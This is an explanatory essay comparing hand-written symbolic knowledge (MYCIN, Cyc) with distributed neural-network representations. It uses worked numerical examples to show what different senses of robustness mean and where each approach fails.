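# Learning from Large Data in Neural Networks, and How Robust the Learned Knowledge Is

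## What symbolic and subsymbolic knowledge are

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose knowledge consists of a large set of numbers. A training procedure adjusts these numbers a little at a time until the program's outputs fit a set of examples well. Chatbots and image recognisers work this way. An older approach, symbolic artificial intelligence, dominated research from the mid-1950s to the mid-1990s. In this approach, people usually write the knowledge as facts and rules in readable symbols, and the program applies them step by step through explicit inference.

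Since the 1980s, defenders of neural networks have argued that knowledge in numerical form is more robust than written rules, meaning that it survives damage, noise and unfamiliar cases in which the rules fail. But these are separate hazards, and a network might survive one and not another. Before testing the claim, it helps to see both kinds of knowledge applied to a task small enough to do by hand.

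### One small task, done twice

Take the question whether an animal can fly. A rule-writer might begin with four lines:

1. Birds fly, unless line 2 applies.
2. Penguins, ostriches and kiwis do not fly.
3. Bats fly.
4. Nothing else flies.

With a stock of facts such as "a robin is a bird", these lines settle most cases. For a robin, the program looks up that fact, finds no matching exception, and concludes that robins fly. Logicians have long used this example. *Non-monotonic Logic*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a reasoner who concludes that Tweety flies because Tweety is a bird and birds usually fly, and who should withdraw that conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin or a kiwi. Anyone can read the four lines, see where an answer came from, and fix a mistake by adding a name to line 2. But the program will wrongly conclude that any flightless bird missing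 from the list can fly.

A network does the same job by arithmetic. It consists of units, each with a number called its activation. The connections between units have strengths, called weights, which may be positive or negative. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, a manifesto for modelling the mind with such networks, Smolensky (1988) describes one unit's influence on another as its activation multiplied by the weight between them. In the most common kind of network, the receiving unit adds up these influences and converts the total into its own activation by a simple formula.

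Suppose a network has four input units, for "has wings", "has feathers", "weighs over 20 kg" and "swims underwater", each with activation 1 for yes and 0 for no. One output unit takes the value 1 ("flies") if its total is above zero, and 0 otherwise. Someone sets the weights by hand as a first guess: +3 for wings, +1 for feathers, −3 for heaviness and −1.5 for swimming. They also add a constant of −2 to every total, so that the output is 0 for an animal with none of these features. The robin scores 3 + 1 − 2 = 2, so the output is "flies". The ostrich scores 3 + 1 − 3 − 2 = −1, so the output is 0. The Adélie penguin, a light bird that swims, scores 3 + 1 − 1.5 − 2 = 0.5, so the network wrongly outputs "flies".

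A network learns from training examples. Each is an input with the right answer attached, here the penguin's four numbers together with "does not fly". The error is the gap between the network's output and that answer, and training adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The penguin's total was too high, so training lowers every number that contributed to it by 0.2. The weight for wings falls to 2.8, feathers to 0.8, swimming to −1.7 and the constant to −2.2. The weight for heaviness stays at −3 because the penguin's input there was 0, so that weight did not affect the total. The new total is −0.3, which gives the correct answer, "does not fly".

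Real training repeats this over many examples, with a graded measure of error and much smaller adjustments. The data can be as simple as the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Zoo* (1990), a public table of 101 animals with yes-or-no entries for hair, feathers, eggs, milk and so on. If the "airborne" column is used as the answer and the other columns as inputs, each row becomes a training example.

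After the single nudge, the network and the four rules compare as follows.

| Animal | Inputs equal to 1 | Total | Network | Rules | In fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | wings, feathers | 1.4 | flies | flies | flies |
| Bat | wings | 0.6 | flies | flies | flies |
| Ostrich | wings, feathers, heavy | −1.6 | no | no | no |
| Adélie penguin | wings, feathers, swims | −0.3 | no | no | no |
| Cat | none | −2.2 | no | no | no |
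| Honeybee | wings | 0.6 | flies | no | flies |
| Puffin | wings, feathers, swims | −0.3 | no | flies | flies |
| Kiwi | wings, feathers | 1.4 | flies | no | no |
| Weka (a flightless rail) | wings, feathers | 1.4 | flies | flies | no |

Nine animals are too few to show whether the rules or the network is better, and a rule-writer could add bees in one more line. But the two make errors on different animals. The network classifies the honeybee correctly, although nobody had bees in mind, because one weight on wings applies to every winged animal. The same sharing makes it misclassify the puffin. The puffin and the penguin are identical on these four inputs, so the weight change that made the network classify the penguin as flightless did the same for the puffin. No choice of weights can separate the two birds without a further input.

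Larger networks arrange their units in layers. *Exploring the Symbolic/Subsymbolic Continuum* (Blank, Meeden and Marshall, 1991) describes the standard three-layer form, in which activation passes over weighted connections from an input layer to a hidden layer and then to an output layer. Hidden units represent neither the question nor the answer, and nobody specifies their activations, which result from training. They allow the effect of one input to depend on another, which a single sum cannot do. For example, weighing over 20 kg could count against a feathered animal but not against a leathery-winged one.

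### Local, distributed and subsymbolic

The flying network represents the robin as the pattern 1, 1, 0, 0 across four units. No single unit stands for the robin, and the unit for wings is just as active for the bat and the ostrich. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) supplied the standard terms in *Distributed Representations*. In a local representation, one unit stands for one item. In a distributed representation, each item is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in representing many items. Whether a representation is local or distributed depends on which items are being represented. The flying network's representation of animals is distributed, though only on a tiny scale, but its representation of features is local because it has one unit for wings and another for feathers.

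"Subsymbolic" is a narrower word, which Smolensky chose for descriptions whose elements correspond to constituents of the symbols in a symbolic program. A subsymbolic system uses many finer-grained elements, the activities of individual units, to represent what a symbolic program represents with one symbol. By his definition, these elements also take part in numerical computation rather than symbol manipulation, so a single step such as fetching a fact from memory becomes a great many small sums.

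By that standard, the flying network is hardly subsymbolic, because its input units mean "has wings" and "has feathers", which are ordinary concepts. Smolensky rejected the idea that each unit should have roughly the meaning of a word, because he thought a network's operations were too simple to do complex work, such as answering questions or judging grammar, on units with such simple meanings. A model that Rumelhart and McClelland built in 1986 to turn English verbs into their past tenses comes closer to what Smolensky had in mind. A person would describe its task in terms of words like "go" and "went", but its units stand for features of sound such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness", and "go" is a pattern across many of them.

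Blank and colleagues suggest telling symbolic and subsymbolic representations apart by seeing what happens when they are replaced. In a symbolic program that handles stories about restaurants, replacing the symbol "waiter" with "xyz" throughout would change nothing, because the symbol is an arbitrary label. A subsymbolic counterpart might be a list of five numbers beginning +0.562, −0.891. The pattern still behaves in much the same way if each number shifts slightly, but replacing it with an arbitrary pattern gives very different results, because training has shaped the original to its use. Blank and colleagues argue that most systems fall somewhere between these extremes. One of their examples is BoltzCONS, a program that keeps ordinary symbolic lists and trees in a distributed memory whose contents gradually degrade as items are added and removed.

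Smolensky argued that networks are subsymbolic even when they run on ordinary computers, which manipulate symbols. The dispute is about what the elements mean, and the symbols in such a program stand for activations and weights rather than for birds or wings. Network researchers disagreed about how far this distinction goes. Hinton and colleagues saw distributed representations as one way of implementing rule systems, not as a rival to them, and thought they had some useful properties that no one would expect from the rules alone. Smolensky held that a complete and exact account exists only at the level of the units, and that any description in everyday concepts will be incomplete, informal or imprecise. If he is right, rules written in everyday concepts cannot fully capture a network's knowledge.

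"Subsymbolic" describes the form of knowledge, while "bottom-up" means that it came from examples rather than from rules somebody stated. People confuse the two because most networks learn and most rule books have authors, but either form of knowledge can come from either source. A decision-tree program such as Ross Quinlan's ID3 can read a table like *Zoo* and produce nested if-then questions, which are symbolic knowledge learned from data. An engineer can also wire a network by hand, as with the first guess at the weights for flying, and Hinton and colleagues discuss networks whose builders specify the connections themselves. So when a trained network outperforms a written rule book, the reason may be the numerical form, the learning, or just the number of examples.

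### Five meanings of "robust"

Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, treat robustness as a relation in which a property of interest, such as a model's accuracy, stays stable within a stated tolerance while something else changes over a stated range. A claim that a network is robust is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what stays stable and what changes. Arguments about networks involve at least five different versions of this relation.

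The oldest sense of robustness concerns damage to the system itself. Cutting the connection from "feathers" in the flying network changes none of the outputs in the table, but cutting the connection from "wings" makes the network classify everything as not flying. Recent work focuses less on this sense. The survey *A.I. Robustness* (2022) names two main branches of research, deliberate attacks and natural disturbances, though it also quotes a definition under which a robust model should be insensitive to inaccuracies in its parameters (its weights).

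Input can be noisy or incomplete even when the system itself is undamaged. If an observer at dusk fails to record the robin's feathers, the robin's total drops to 0.6 and the output is still right. The written rules do worse if the observer cannot tell that the animal is a bird, because line 1 then cannot be applied. In a network this small, a missing input has the same effect as a cut connection. The effects can differ in a network with hidden layers, because damage can also occur in the units between input and output.

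A system can also fail when conditions change, even if it is intact and every input is accurate. The training distribution is the range and frequencies of cases from which the training examples came, and a distribution shift is a difference between it and the cases met in use. The flying network would make repeated mistakes in New Zealand, where the weka, the kiwi and several other light, feathered birds do not fly. Freiesleben and Grote describe a model that had matched certified ophthalmologists at diagnosing diabetic eye disease but could not grade many of the images in a field study in Thailand, where the lighting was poor.

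A system can fail on new combinations of familiar parts. The largest pterosaurs had wings, no feathers and a weight far above 20 kg. Each of those inputs is familiar from the bat or the ostrich, but no training example combined them. Their total is −2.4, so the system predicts that the animal could not fly, although most palaeontologists think it could. The problem is harder in language, because "the hawk chased the owl" and "the owl chased the hawk" contain the same words but differ in meaning. A network with one input unit per word, and nothing to mark word order, would receive identical inputs for both.

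The remaining sense of robustness is resistance to deliberate attack, in which someone chooses a change that will produce a wrong answer, perhaps using knowledge of the network's weights.

Success in one of these senses is poor evidence of success in the others. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) advises auditors that a robustness claim has to name the system, the condition and the pass mark, and that evidence for the claim does not carry over to every other kind of change. For example, a claim could be that an image classifier keeps a minimum accuracy under random noise of a given severity. Official standards can be less specific. According to *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), an existing standard for neural networks describes robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances, which no working system is likely to do.

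The distinction between random errors and errors chosen by an opponent applies across all five senses. Suppose one of the cat's four inputs, which are all 0, is recorded wrongly. A false entry for feathers, heaviness or swimming leaves the total below zero, but a false entry for wings raises it to 0.6, and the network wrongly classifies the cat as able to fly. The network is therefore right three times out of four if the error is random and never right if an opponent chooses it, although the network, the cat and the size of the change are the same in both cases.

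*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) expresses this in symbols for a classifier f, an input x and its correct label y. Corruption robustness is the probability that f(c(x)) = y, averaged over corruptions c such as blur, snow and fog, ideally weighted by how often each occurs. Adversarial robustness is the lowest probability that f(x + δ) = y over all changes δ within a small size limit b. The average is more useful for a camera in bad weather, and the worst case for a camera that someone is trying to fool. Even the average can mislead, because a very accurate classifier may lose a lot of accuracy in fog and still make fewer errors there than a mediocre one whose accuracy barely changes. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore report how much performance drops under corruption as well as the performance itself.

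In practice, a network can have average-case robustness without worst-case robustness. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites an earlier proof that a network can withstand random noise and remain vulnerable to attack. Hendrycks and Dietterich found a similar difference in experiments with a defence against attacks. Other researchers had already found a way around the defence, but it still gave substantial protection against common disturbances not chosen by an attacker.

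## The case for knowledge written by hand

The founders of symbolic AI thought that intelligence consists of manipulating symbols. Newell and Simon (1975) set out this view in their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. They defined a physical symbol system as a machine that combines symbols, which can be physical patterns of any kind, into larger structures called expressions. The machine also has processes for creating, copying, changing and destroying these expressions.

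Designation and interpretation connect these patterns to the world. An expression designates an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. If an expression designates a process, the system can interpret the expression by carrying out that process. In the four-line program about flight, "penguin" designates penguins because the program treats them differently from other birds. Line 1 designates a process because the program can carry it out.

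Newell and Simon hypothesised that being a physical symbol system is both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. They expected anything with general intelligence to turn out, on analysis, to be such a system. They also expected that people could organise any large enough system of this kind to show general intelligence, with roughly the scope of human action. They compared the hypothesis to the germ theory of disease, which told doctors what kind of cause to look for even though some diseases have other causes. They said the hypothesis could be false and that only evidence could settle the matter.

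The hypothesis doesn't require people to write the knowledge, since programs can also learn symbolic rules from examples, so the case for writing it by hand needs other reasons. Smolensky gave some of the best, although he was arguing for networks. Many people can read written knowledge, and different people can check whether a conclusion follows from it and reach the same verdict. Even a novice can apply it, because the steps of inference require very little experience of the subject. Someone who has never seen a kiwi can use line 2 of the flight rules. For the same reason, forecasters can apply the equations of physics to weather that nobody has recorded. Smolensky thought that science, law and large organisations put their knowledge into words because they need these properties.

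### One rule at work

MYCIN, a program that researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s, shows these virtues in practice. It advised doctors on treating blood infections and meningitis, and it was an early expert system, a program that holds a specialist's knowledge as rules. Shortliffe, in *Details of the Consultation System*, gives a typical rule, which in plain English reads:

- If the organism is gram-negative (a result from a standard dye test), and
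- it is rod-shaped, and
- it is aerobic (it grows in oxygen),
- then there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*.

The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 for a disproved statement to +1 for a certain one. Facts about the patient have certainty factors too. Suppose the dye test is certain (1.0), the rod shape is fairly clear (0.8) and the need for oxygen is less so (0.6). MYCIN takes the lowest of the three, 0.6, as its certainty that all the conditions hold. It multiplies this by the rule's 0.8 and concludes with certainty 0.48 that the organism belongs to the family. If a separate rule supports the same conclusion at 0.5, the program adds half of the difference between 0.48 and 1, which gives 0.48 + 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.74.

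Written rules therefore need not be all-or-nothing. If the evidence about oxygen weakens from 0.6 to 0.3, the rule's conclusion weakens from 0.48 to 0.24. The rule still cuts off abruptly at low certainty, because MYCIN treats any condition with a certainty of 0.2 or less as false, and the rule then has no effect.

van Melle, in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, explains how the program strings rules together. It starts from a goal, such as identifying an organism, and retrieves every rule whose conclusion bears on that goal. If one of those rules depends on an unknown fact, finding that fact becomes a new goal. The program puts a question to the doctor when its rules cannot supply the answer.

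Knowledge written by hand makes a program's reasoning easy to inspect. In one consultation, MYCIN prompted the doctor to say whether the laboratory had added penicillinase, an enzyme that breaks down penicillin, to a blood sample. The doctor could type "WHY" to see the rule the program was actually using, which showed that the answer would help establish whether the organism was a contaminant. Typing "WHY" again showed the next rule, that an organism that was not a contaminant was evidence of significant disease. A third "WHY" showed that significant disease determined which organisms needed treatment.

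MYCIN's advice was good as well as readable. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues gave ten difficult meningitis cases to MYCIN, five specialists on the Stanford faculty, two less senior doctors and a medical student. Eight outside specialists then rated the prescriptions without knowing that a program had produced any of them. They judged MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable 65% of the time, compared with an average of 55.5% for the faculty members and 30% for the student. The best faculty member scored 62.5%, two ratings out of 80 behind MYCIN, so the safest conclusion is that the program matched specialists on this narrow task.

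In one of the ten cases, the patient had purple spots on the skin, an important clue to one type of meningitis. According to Yu and colleagues, MYCIN would have treated for that type even if the doctor had overlooked the spots, because the patient's age and spinal fluid also suggested it. Knowledge written by hand can therefore be robust to a missing input if it includes more than one way to reach the conclusion.

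### What the rules cost

MYCIN had 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978, and people had to supply them all. Ordinarily a medical expert stated each piece of knowledge in English and a programmer turned it into code. Van Melle reports that the program's backward reasoning from goals often confused experts at first, and that the simple rule format could not always represent the many aspects of a medical decision. A few experts felt that writing rules had made their own decisions more consistent. But Smolensky observed that for many subjects, including common sense, putting expertise into rules seemed impractical.

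Rules can also conflict. For an infection with the bacterium *Bacteroides*, one MYCIN rule recommends five drugs and rates clindamycin and chloramphenicol highest, at 0.99 each. Another rule excludes clindamycin, along with vancomycin and three other drugs, if the patient has meningitis. MYCIN can handle *Bacteroides* meningitis because somebody foresaw the problem and wrote the exclusion. Finding conflicts becomes harder as rules accumulate, because 200 rules form 19,900 pairs and 500 form 124,750. Most pairs concern different questions and cannot conflict, but the people writing the rules need to know which ones can. They also have to revisit old rules as medicine changes. Doctors now commonly give vancomycin for bacterial meningitis, so the exclusion would need rewriting.

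The most serious weakness of hand-written knowledge appears in cases it does not fully cover. *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) gives an example from MYCIN. When told that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, the program recommended two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would probably have killed the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died long before then, because cholera causes severe diarrhoea that needs its own treatment. MYCIN had no representation of death, and its output did not warn the doctor that the program could not handle the case.

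MYCIN failed less dangerously when a bacterium was missing from its list. Scientists came to understand *Legionella*, the cause of Legionnaires' disease, only after the Stanford team had finished the program. MYCIN replied to a new bacterium with "unrecognized response", which at least made the gap obvious. McCarthy called expert systems brittle because they are hard to extend beyond their original scope and usually cannot detect their own limits. MYCIN never went into routine use, and some of the specialists he consulted blamed its inability to detect its limits.

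### Cyc and the missing common sense

Douglas Lenat thought that the cure for brittleness was more written knowledge, of a more general kind. He began the Cyc project in 1984, and *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) explained the reasoning behind it. When people's specialist knowledge fails, they fall back on more general knowledge, which is less powerful but applies more widely. An expert system can't do this because it lacks both the facts in an encyclopedia and the facts that the encyclopedia's writers assume every reader knows, such as that an object cannot be in two places at once.

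Lenat (1995) gave more examples. People have to be awake to eat, and they cannot remember events that have not happened yet. Half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. By then Cyc contained about a million such statements. *Common Sense Reasoning*, an account by the Cyc team, adds that inanimate objects do not get diseases. A program for diagnosing skin diseases would need this fact if somebody described a rusty car to it.

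Lenat and colleagues expected the same store of knowledge to ease the second problem, the labour of writing rules, which they called the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. The more a system contains, the more likely a new item is to resemble an old one that a person can copy and edit. Analogies would speed this up. If Cyc held a detailed comparison between medicine and warfare, and a military rule about infiltrators had no medical counterpart, the program could suggest one and make most of the substitutions itself. Lenat predicted that Cyc would eventually learn by reading ordinary text and running its own experiments.

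In 1986 Lenat estimated that the job would take at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, and probably twice as much. Liu (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, used archival research to estimate the eventual totals at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million, or nearly $7 an assertion. Lenat's upper estimate of the labour was about right, but the takeoff in learning he had predicted did not come, even with many times more assertions than he first thought necessary.

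Cyc had some practical results. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that its backers considered it ready for commercial use after 31 years. Liu still judges the project a failure, finds no evidence of general intelligence in it, and says the secrecy of Lenat's company, Cycorp, made matters worse. *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (Wolfram, 2023) is kinder, calling Cyc a "magnificent experiment", but one that demonstrated the need to go beyond logic.

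Cyc is strong evidence that people cannot produce general intelligence just by writing down a very large number of common-sense statements and connecting them with logic. It is weaker evidence against Newell and Simon's hypothesis, which allows for further organisation of a symbol system, so a defender can always blame the way Lenat's team organised Cyc. That defence also makes the sufficiency half of the hypothesis very hard to refute.

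### Two kinds of brittleness

McCarthy agreed with Lenat about common sense and doubted that networks were the alternative. In *Notes on Proper Treatment of Connectionism (PTC)*, a reply to Smolensky's manifesto, McCarthy (1988) complains that "brittleness" has no single meaning. He thought networks deal with the kind of brittleness that partial conclusions can reduce. One example is the flying network's correct answer for a robin whose feathers were not recorded. McCarthy saw no sign that networks had what he called elaboration tolerance, the ability of a representation to take in new kinds of fact without being rebuilt.

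*Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism* (McCarthy, 1987) considers a network that classified rooms by their contents, such as a stove. If somebody wanted to teach it that a butler's pantry is the room between the kitchen and the dining room, it could not represent "between", because its inputs describe only one room at a time. Its builders might have to build a different network without reusing any of the old one. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn raised a related objection about structured thought in 1988.

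McCarthy's other example was NETtalk, a network that learned to read English aloud by adjusting about 20,000 weights. A person who is told that in Chinese names the letter Q sounds like "ch" and X like "sh" can use this at once. He thought it obvious that people don't do this by instantly adjusting thousands of connections, and asked how a system like NETtalk could use such a rule as soon as it was told.

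Hand-written systems do not always pass this test either. McCarthy himself said that MYCIN could not compare two patients because its rules had no variable that could stand for a patient, and that this made it difficult to modify the program to learn from experience. Networks can now handle the NETtalk example. A current chatbot can follow the instruction about Q and X as soon as a user types it, with no change to its weights. Smolensky anticipated something like this in 1988. He expected that a network able to process language could store a verbal rule as a pattern of activity and then follow it step by step. But the chatbot's new knowledge comes from a written sentence, which it needs again in the next conversation unless some other system stores it.

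### Joining the two

If written rules are easy to check and learned patterns cope better with untidy input, an obvious response is to use both. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for combining them throughout his career. *The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) proposes systems that learn from data but also contain explicit knowledge, methods of reasoning, and internal models that keep track of objects and events.

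His simplest argument uses a network that has to copy a binary number. The training examples are 0010, 1000, 1010 and 0100, each paired with itself. The network then copies 1110 correctly, but given 1111 it typically outputs 1110. The last input digit was 0 in every training example, so the weights leading from it never changed, and the network learned that the last output should be 0. A person sees the rule "the output equals the input" and applies it to every digit. A symbolic program can do this too, because its rule contains a variable that stands for any number.

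Marcus also tested GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Given a text in which six frogs were on a log, two left and three joined, it continued with seventeen frogs. He predicted that systems without detailed internal models of the world, and the means to reason over them, would "forever resemble GPT-2". He rejected the computer scientist Rich Sutton's argument that general methods with more computing power beat human knowledge, saying that Sutton's examples came from closed tasks such as board games and speech recognition.

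The prediction has held up poorly in one respect. Current language models easily handle questions like the one about frogs, though nobody wrote a model of frogs and logs for them. They may have learned internal models, which would fit part of what Marcus wanted but not his case for building such knowledge in. The more modest idea of combining the two approaches has held up better. Many chatbots can now run conventional programs for calculation and data analysis, which adds exact symbolic steps to a learned system.

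Lenat came to favour a combination as well. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), one of his last papers, he and Marcus suggested using a system like Cyc to catch false statements from language models, and using language models to propose new entries for Cyc. The second suggestion would address the bottleneck of writing entries by hand, which had held Cyc back for decades.

### Guessing a proof and checking it

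In 1988, Smolensky described the clearest example of such a partnership, which comes from mathematics. He imagined a system in which an intuitive part proposes goals and steps for a proof, and a rule interpreter checks that each step is valid. The intuitive part would replace the long search through possible steps that a purely symbolic program has to make, and the checks would keep its mistakes out of the finished proof.

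A small theorem shows how finding a proof differs from checking it. Proving that the sum of two even numbers, 2m and 2n, is even requires finding a whole number that gives 2m + 2n when doubled. The guess m × n fails because 2 × m × n is not generally equal to 2m + 2n, but m + n works, as simple algebra confirms. A hard theorem may require thousands of such choices, and finding good ones takes most of the effort, though checking each one is still mechanical.

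Lean is a computer language for writing proofs that a program can check in this way. Its core is a small program, written by people, that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules of logic. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. A Lean version followed the next day, and OpenAI published both in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026). In November a research system running an Anthropic model proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, about the limits of quantum computers. Scott Aaronson, in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026), reports that the proof has a Lean certificate and that human experts have gone through and understood it.

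Unlike Smolensky's rule interpreter, Lean is an ordinary program outside the network, and its checking is exact. Smolensky wanted a single network to contain both the intuition and the rule interpreter, and he accepted that its rule-following would be only approximate. He conceded that a hybrid might have practical value, but he worried about how its two halves would communicate. In practice they can communicate through text. The model writes a proof in Lean's language, and Lean returns error messages that the model can use to try again.

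Defenders of symbolic knowledge can fairly credit it for the certainty of the result, which comes from explicit rules that anyone can inspect and does not depend on trusting the network. The checker also makes the whole system more robust than its learned part, since a bad guess wastes computing time but cannot make an invalid proof valid. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, which they can do because it is written in readable symbols.

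Defenders of networks can credit them with discovering these proofs. Nobody wrote down rules for finding them, and symbolic programs had struggled with that part of the task. Newell and Simon's example of an instructive failure was a theorem-proving program that failed because the number of possible steps grew explosively. Their claim that intelligence requires a symbol system is harder to judge here. The models read and write symbols, but they choose the next step using learned weights that do not individually represent mathematical ideas.

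The partnership works so well because mathematics has complete written rules for what counts as a correct proof, whereas medicine has no such rules for treatment. The eight outside specialists disagreed about MYCIN's prescription of penicillin for one patient with meningitis. Four had prescribed the same drug, and the other four judged the prescription unacceptable because they wanted to add a second drug.

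## The case for distributed representations

The specialists who disagreed about MYCIN's penicillin had no complete set of rules to settle it. Much expert judgement also lacks complete rules, as does most of what people do when they see, move and talk. In the 1980s a research group based at the University of California, San Diego argued that such knowledge needs a different form. *Parallel Distributed Processing* (Rumelhart and McClelland, 1986) collected the group's work. The title refers to networks in which many simple units work at the same time, usually with distributed representations. Smolensky, a member of the group, took its ideas further in his 1988 manifesto.

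The group attributed robustness to how a network represents knowledge, not to how much data it learned from. In its view, a network that represents each item as a pattern over many units can recall the item from a poor cue, apply what it learns to similar items, weigh many considerations at once and keep working after losing some of its parts. Smolensky said these benefits come "for free", because nobody has to program them separately.

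### Recall from a poor cue

An ordinary computer stores each item at a numbered location, and a program needs that number to fetch it. People can instead recall an item from a description of its content. Hinton and colleagues give the example of trying to think of an intelligent actor who is also a politician. People often succeed at this even when part of the description is wrong. In that case, a program that discards every record that doesn't fully match would discard the right person.

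In pattern completion, a partial description activates some of the units in a distributed memory, and the connections between units fill in the rest. *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, the book's opening chapter, by McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton, describes a related network that produces the smell of an object from the sight of it and is small enough to check by hand. Four units represent the sight of a rose as +1, −1, −1, +1, and four others represent its smell as −1, −1, +1, +1. The weight from each sight unit to each smell unit is a quarter of the product of their activations, so the weights into the first smell unit are −0.25, +0.25, +0.25 and −0.25. Given the full sight of the rose, each sight unit contributes −0.25 to that smell unit, and the total is the correct −1.

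Suppose the third sight value is missing and counts as 0. The total for the first smell unit is then −0.75, and the other three smell units also have the right sign at three-quarters strength. If the third value is wrong, +1 instead of −1, its contribution cancels one of the others and the strength falls to half. Every sign is still right because the three correct values outweigh the wrong one, without anything in the network detecting the error.

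The same sixteen weights can also store the link between the sight and smell of a steak. McClelland and colleagues add the weights for the steak to the weights for the rose, and each sight then produces the right smell. This works because the two sights are uncorrelated. Multiplying them unit by unit and adding the products gives zero, so neither sight has any effect through the other's weights. But storing the second memory makes the network less tolerant of errors in the input. If the rose's third sight value is wrong now, two smell units still have the right activation, but the other two each receive a total input of zero.

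McClelland and Rumelhart (1985), in *Distributed Memory and the Representation of General and Specific Information*, interconnected eight units so that part of a pattern could restore the rest. They presented one pattern ten times, adjusting the weights each time, and then supplied only half of it. The four missing units took the correct signs with a strength of 0.4, compared with 0.6 for the four supplied units. When they instead reversed the sign of one input, that unit settled at +0.1. Before training, the same input would have produced +0.5, so training removed most but not all of the error.

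Recall from poor cues does not require distributed representations, however. One of the group's best-known demonstrations is a network that stores facts about the members of two gangs, the Jets and the Sharks. Activating the units for "Shark" and "in his 20s" retrieves Ken, the only person who fits. A misleading cue does little harm unless it makes the description fit someone else better. McClelland and colleagues called this property graceful degradation, but their network uses a local representation, with a separate unit for each gang member. It tolerates misleading cues because its units add up evidence instead of eliminating candidates one cue at a time. Hinton and colleagues acknowledged that some local models share several of the advantages they described.

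Pattern completion can also fill in wrong information. If the gang network has no record of what Lance does for a living, the units for people who resemble him become partly active and together activate "burglar". This is correct, but McClelland and colleagues admit that it could have been wrong. Hinton and colleagues saw no sharp line in such a memory between remembering and plausible reconstruction. A pattern may be stable because the network once stored it, or because the weights for several other patterns happen to support it. They called the second case confabulation, and noted that the person remembering may be unable to tell the difference. They counted this in the theory's favour because human memory has the same fault.

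But it is a serious fault for someone relying on the answer. MYCIN at least returned "unrecognized response" when given a new bacterium, whereas a memory that completes patterns tends to return the closest pattern it has stored. The weaker activations in the rose example could serve as a warning, but only if another part of the system used them.

### From chimpanzees to gorillas

Someone who learns that chimpanzees like onions will probably think it more likely that gorillas do too. In a network with one unit per animal, changing the connections of the chimpanzee unit doesn't affect the gorilla unit, so the builder has to add another process, such as letting activation spread between related animals. Hinton and colleagues pointed out that a distributed network doesn't need this. If chimpanzees and gorillas have similar patterns, they share many of the same active units, and any change to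 the weights from those units affects what the network infers about both animals.

If the person then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, the estimate for gorillas should fall again. Hinton and colleagues explained how a network can produce this result too. One group of units has the same pattern for every ape, and another has a different pattern for each species. A new fact about chimpanzees changes the weights from both groups, because the network has no information about whether the fact is true of apes in general.

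Suppose each ape activates four units, two that all apes share and two of its own, and an output unit for "likes onions" adds up the weights from the active units. The weights start at 0, and the target is 1 for yes and 0 for no. After each fact, the network divides the error equally among the four active weights.

| Fact learned | Chimpanzee | Gibbon | Orangutan | Gorilla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
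| Chimpanzees like onions | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gibbons do not | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Orangutans do not | 0.625 | −0.125 | 0 | 0.125 |

The gorilla's total rises to 0.5 and then falls to 0.125, although the network has received no facts about gorillas. A person writing rules would have to choose at the start between "chimpanzees like onions" and "apes like onions", and might have to correct the rule later. But the chimpanzee's total also falls, from 1 to 0.625, even though nobody has contradicted the original fact. The network has to be trained on that fact again, and in practice it would need many passes through all the examples.

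The same sharing can separate a general pattern from accidental variations. McClelland and Rumelhart trained a network on dogs, cats and bagels, using sixteen units for an object's appearance and eight for its name. Each value had a one in ten chance of being reversed, so most of the examples were imperfect. After 50 examples of each kind, the correct name produced the right sign on all sixteen appearance units, and the typical appearance produced the right name. The random errors had largely cancelled out, while the examples' common features had accumulated in the weights. The network distinguished dogs from cats even though their patterns were similar, but given a fragment that fitted both animals, it would produce a blend of the two.

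Similar items tend to have similar effects. Hinton and colleagues noted that people call this generalisation when it helps and interference when it harms. The flying network's mistake about the puffin after training on the penguin is an example of interference.

### Many soft constraints at once

A connection in a network usually has no consequence on its own, unlike a rule such as "penguins do not fly". Smolensky described each connection as a soft constraint. A positive weight between two units means that if one is active, the other should be too, and a negative weight means the opposite. The larger the weight, the more the constraint matters. Other constraints can override any one of them, so a conclusion follows only from the whole set. In the flying network, wings count towards flight, but an ostrich's heavy body counts against it more strongly. Adding a constraint can also reverse an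 earlier conclusion, as learning that Tweety is a penguin should reverse the conclusion that Tweety flies.

McClelland and colleagues illustrate this with a model of reading that has units for the letters in each position and for whole four-letter words. Suppose a reader sees YEAD with its second letter partly hidden, so that it could be E or F. No word matches the whole string, but several words with E in second place match two of the visible letters. YEAR matches the Y and A, while BEAD, DEAD, HEAD and READ match the A and D. The units for these words become partly active and send activation back to the unit for E. No similar group of words supports F, so E becomes more active. The network's response fits English spelling patterns, although it contains no spelling rules and no unit for YEAD.

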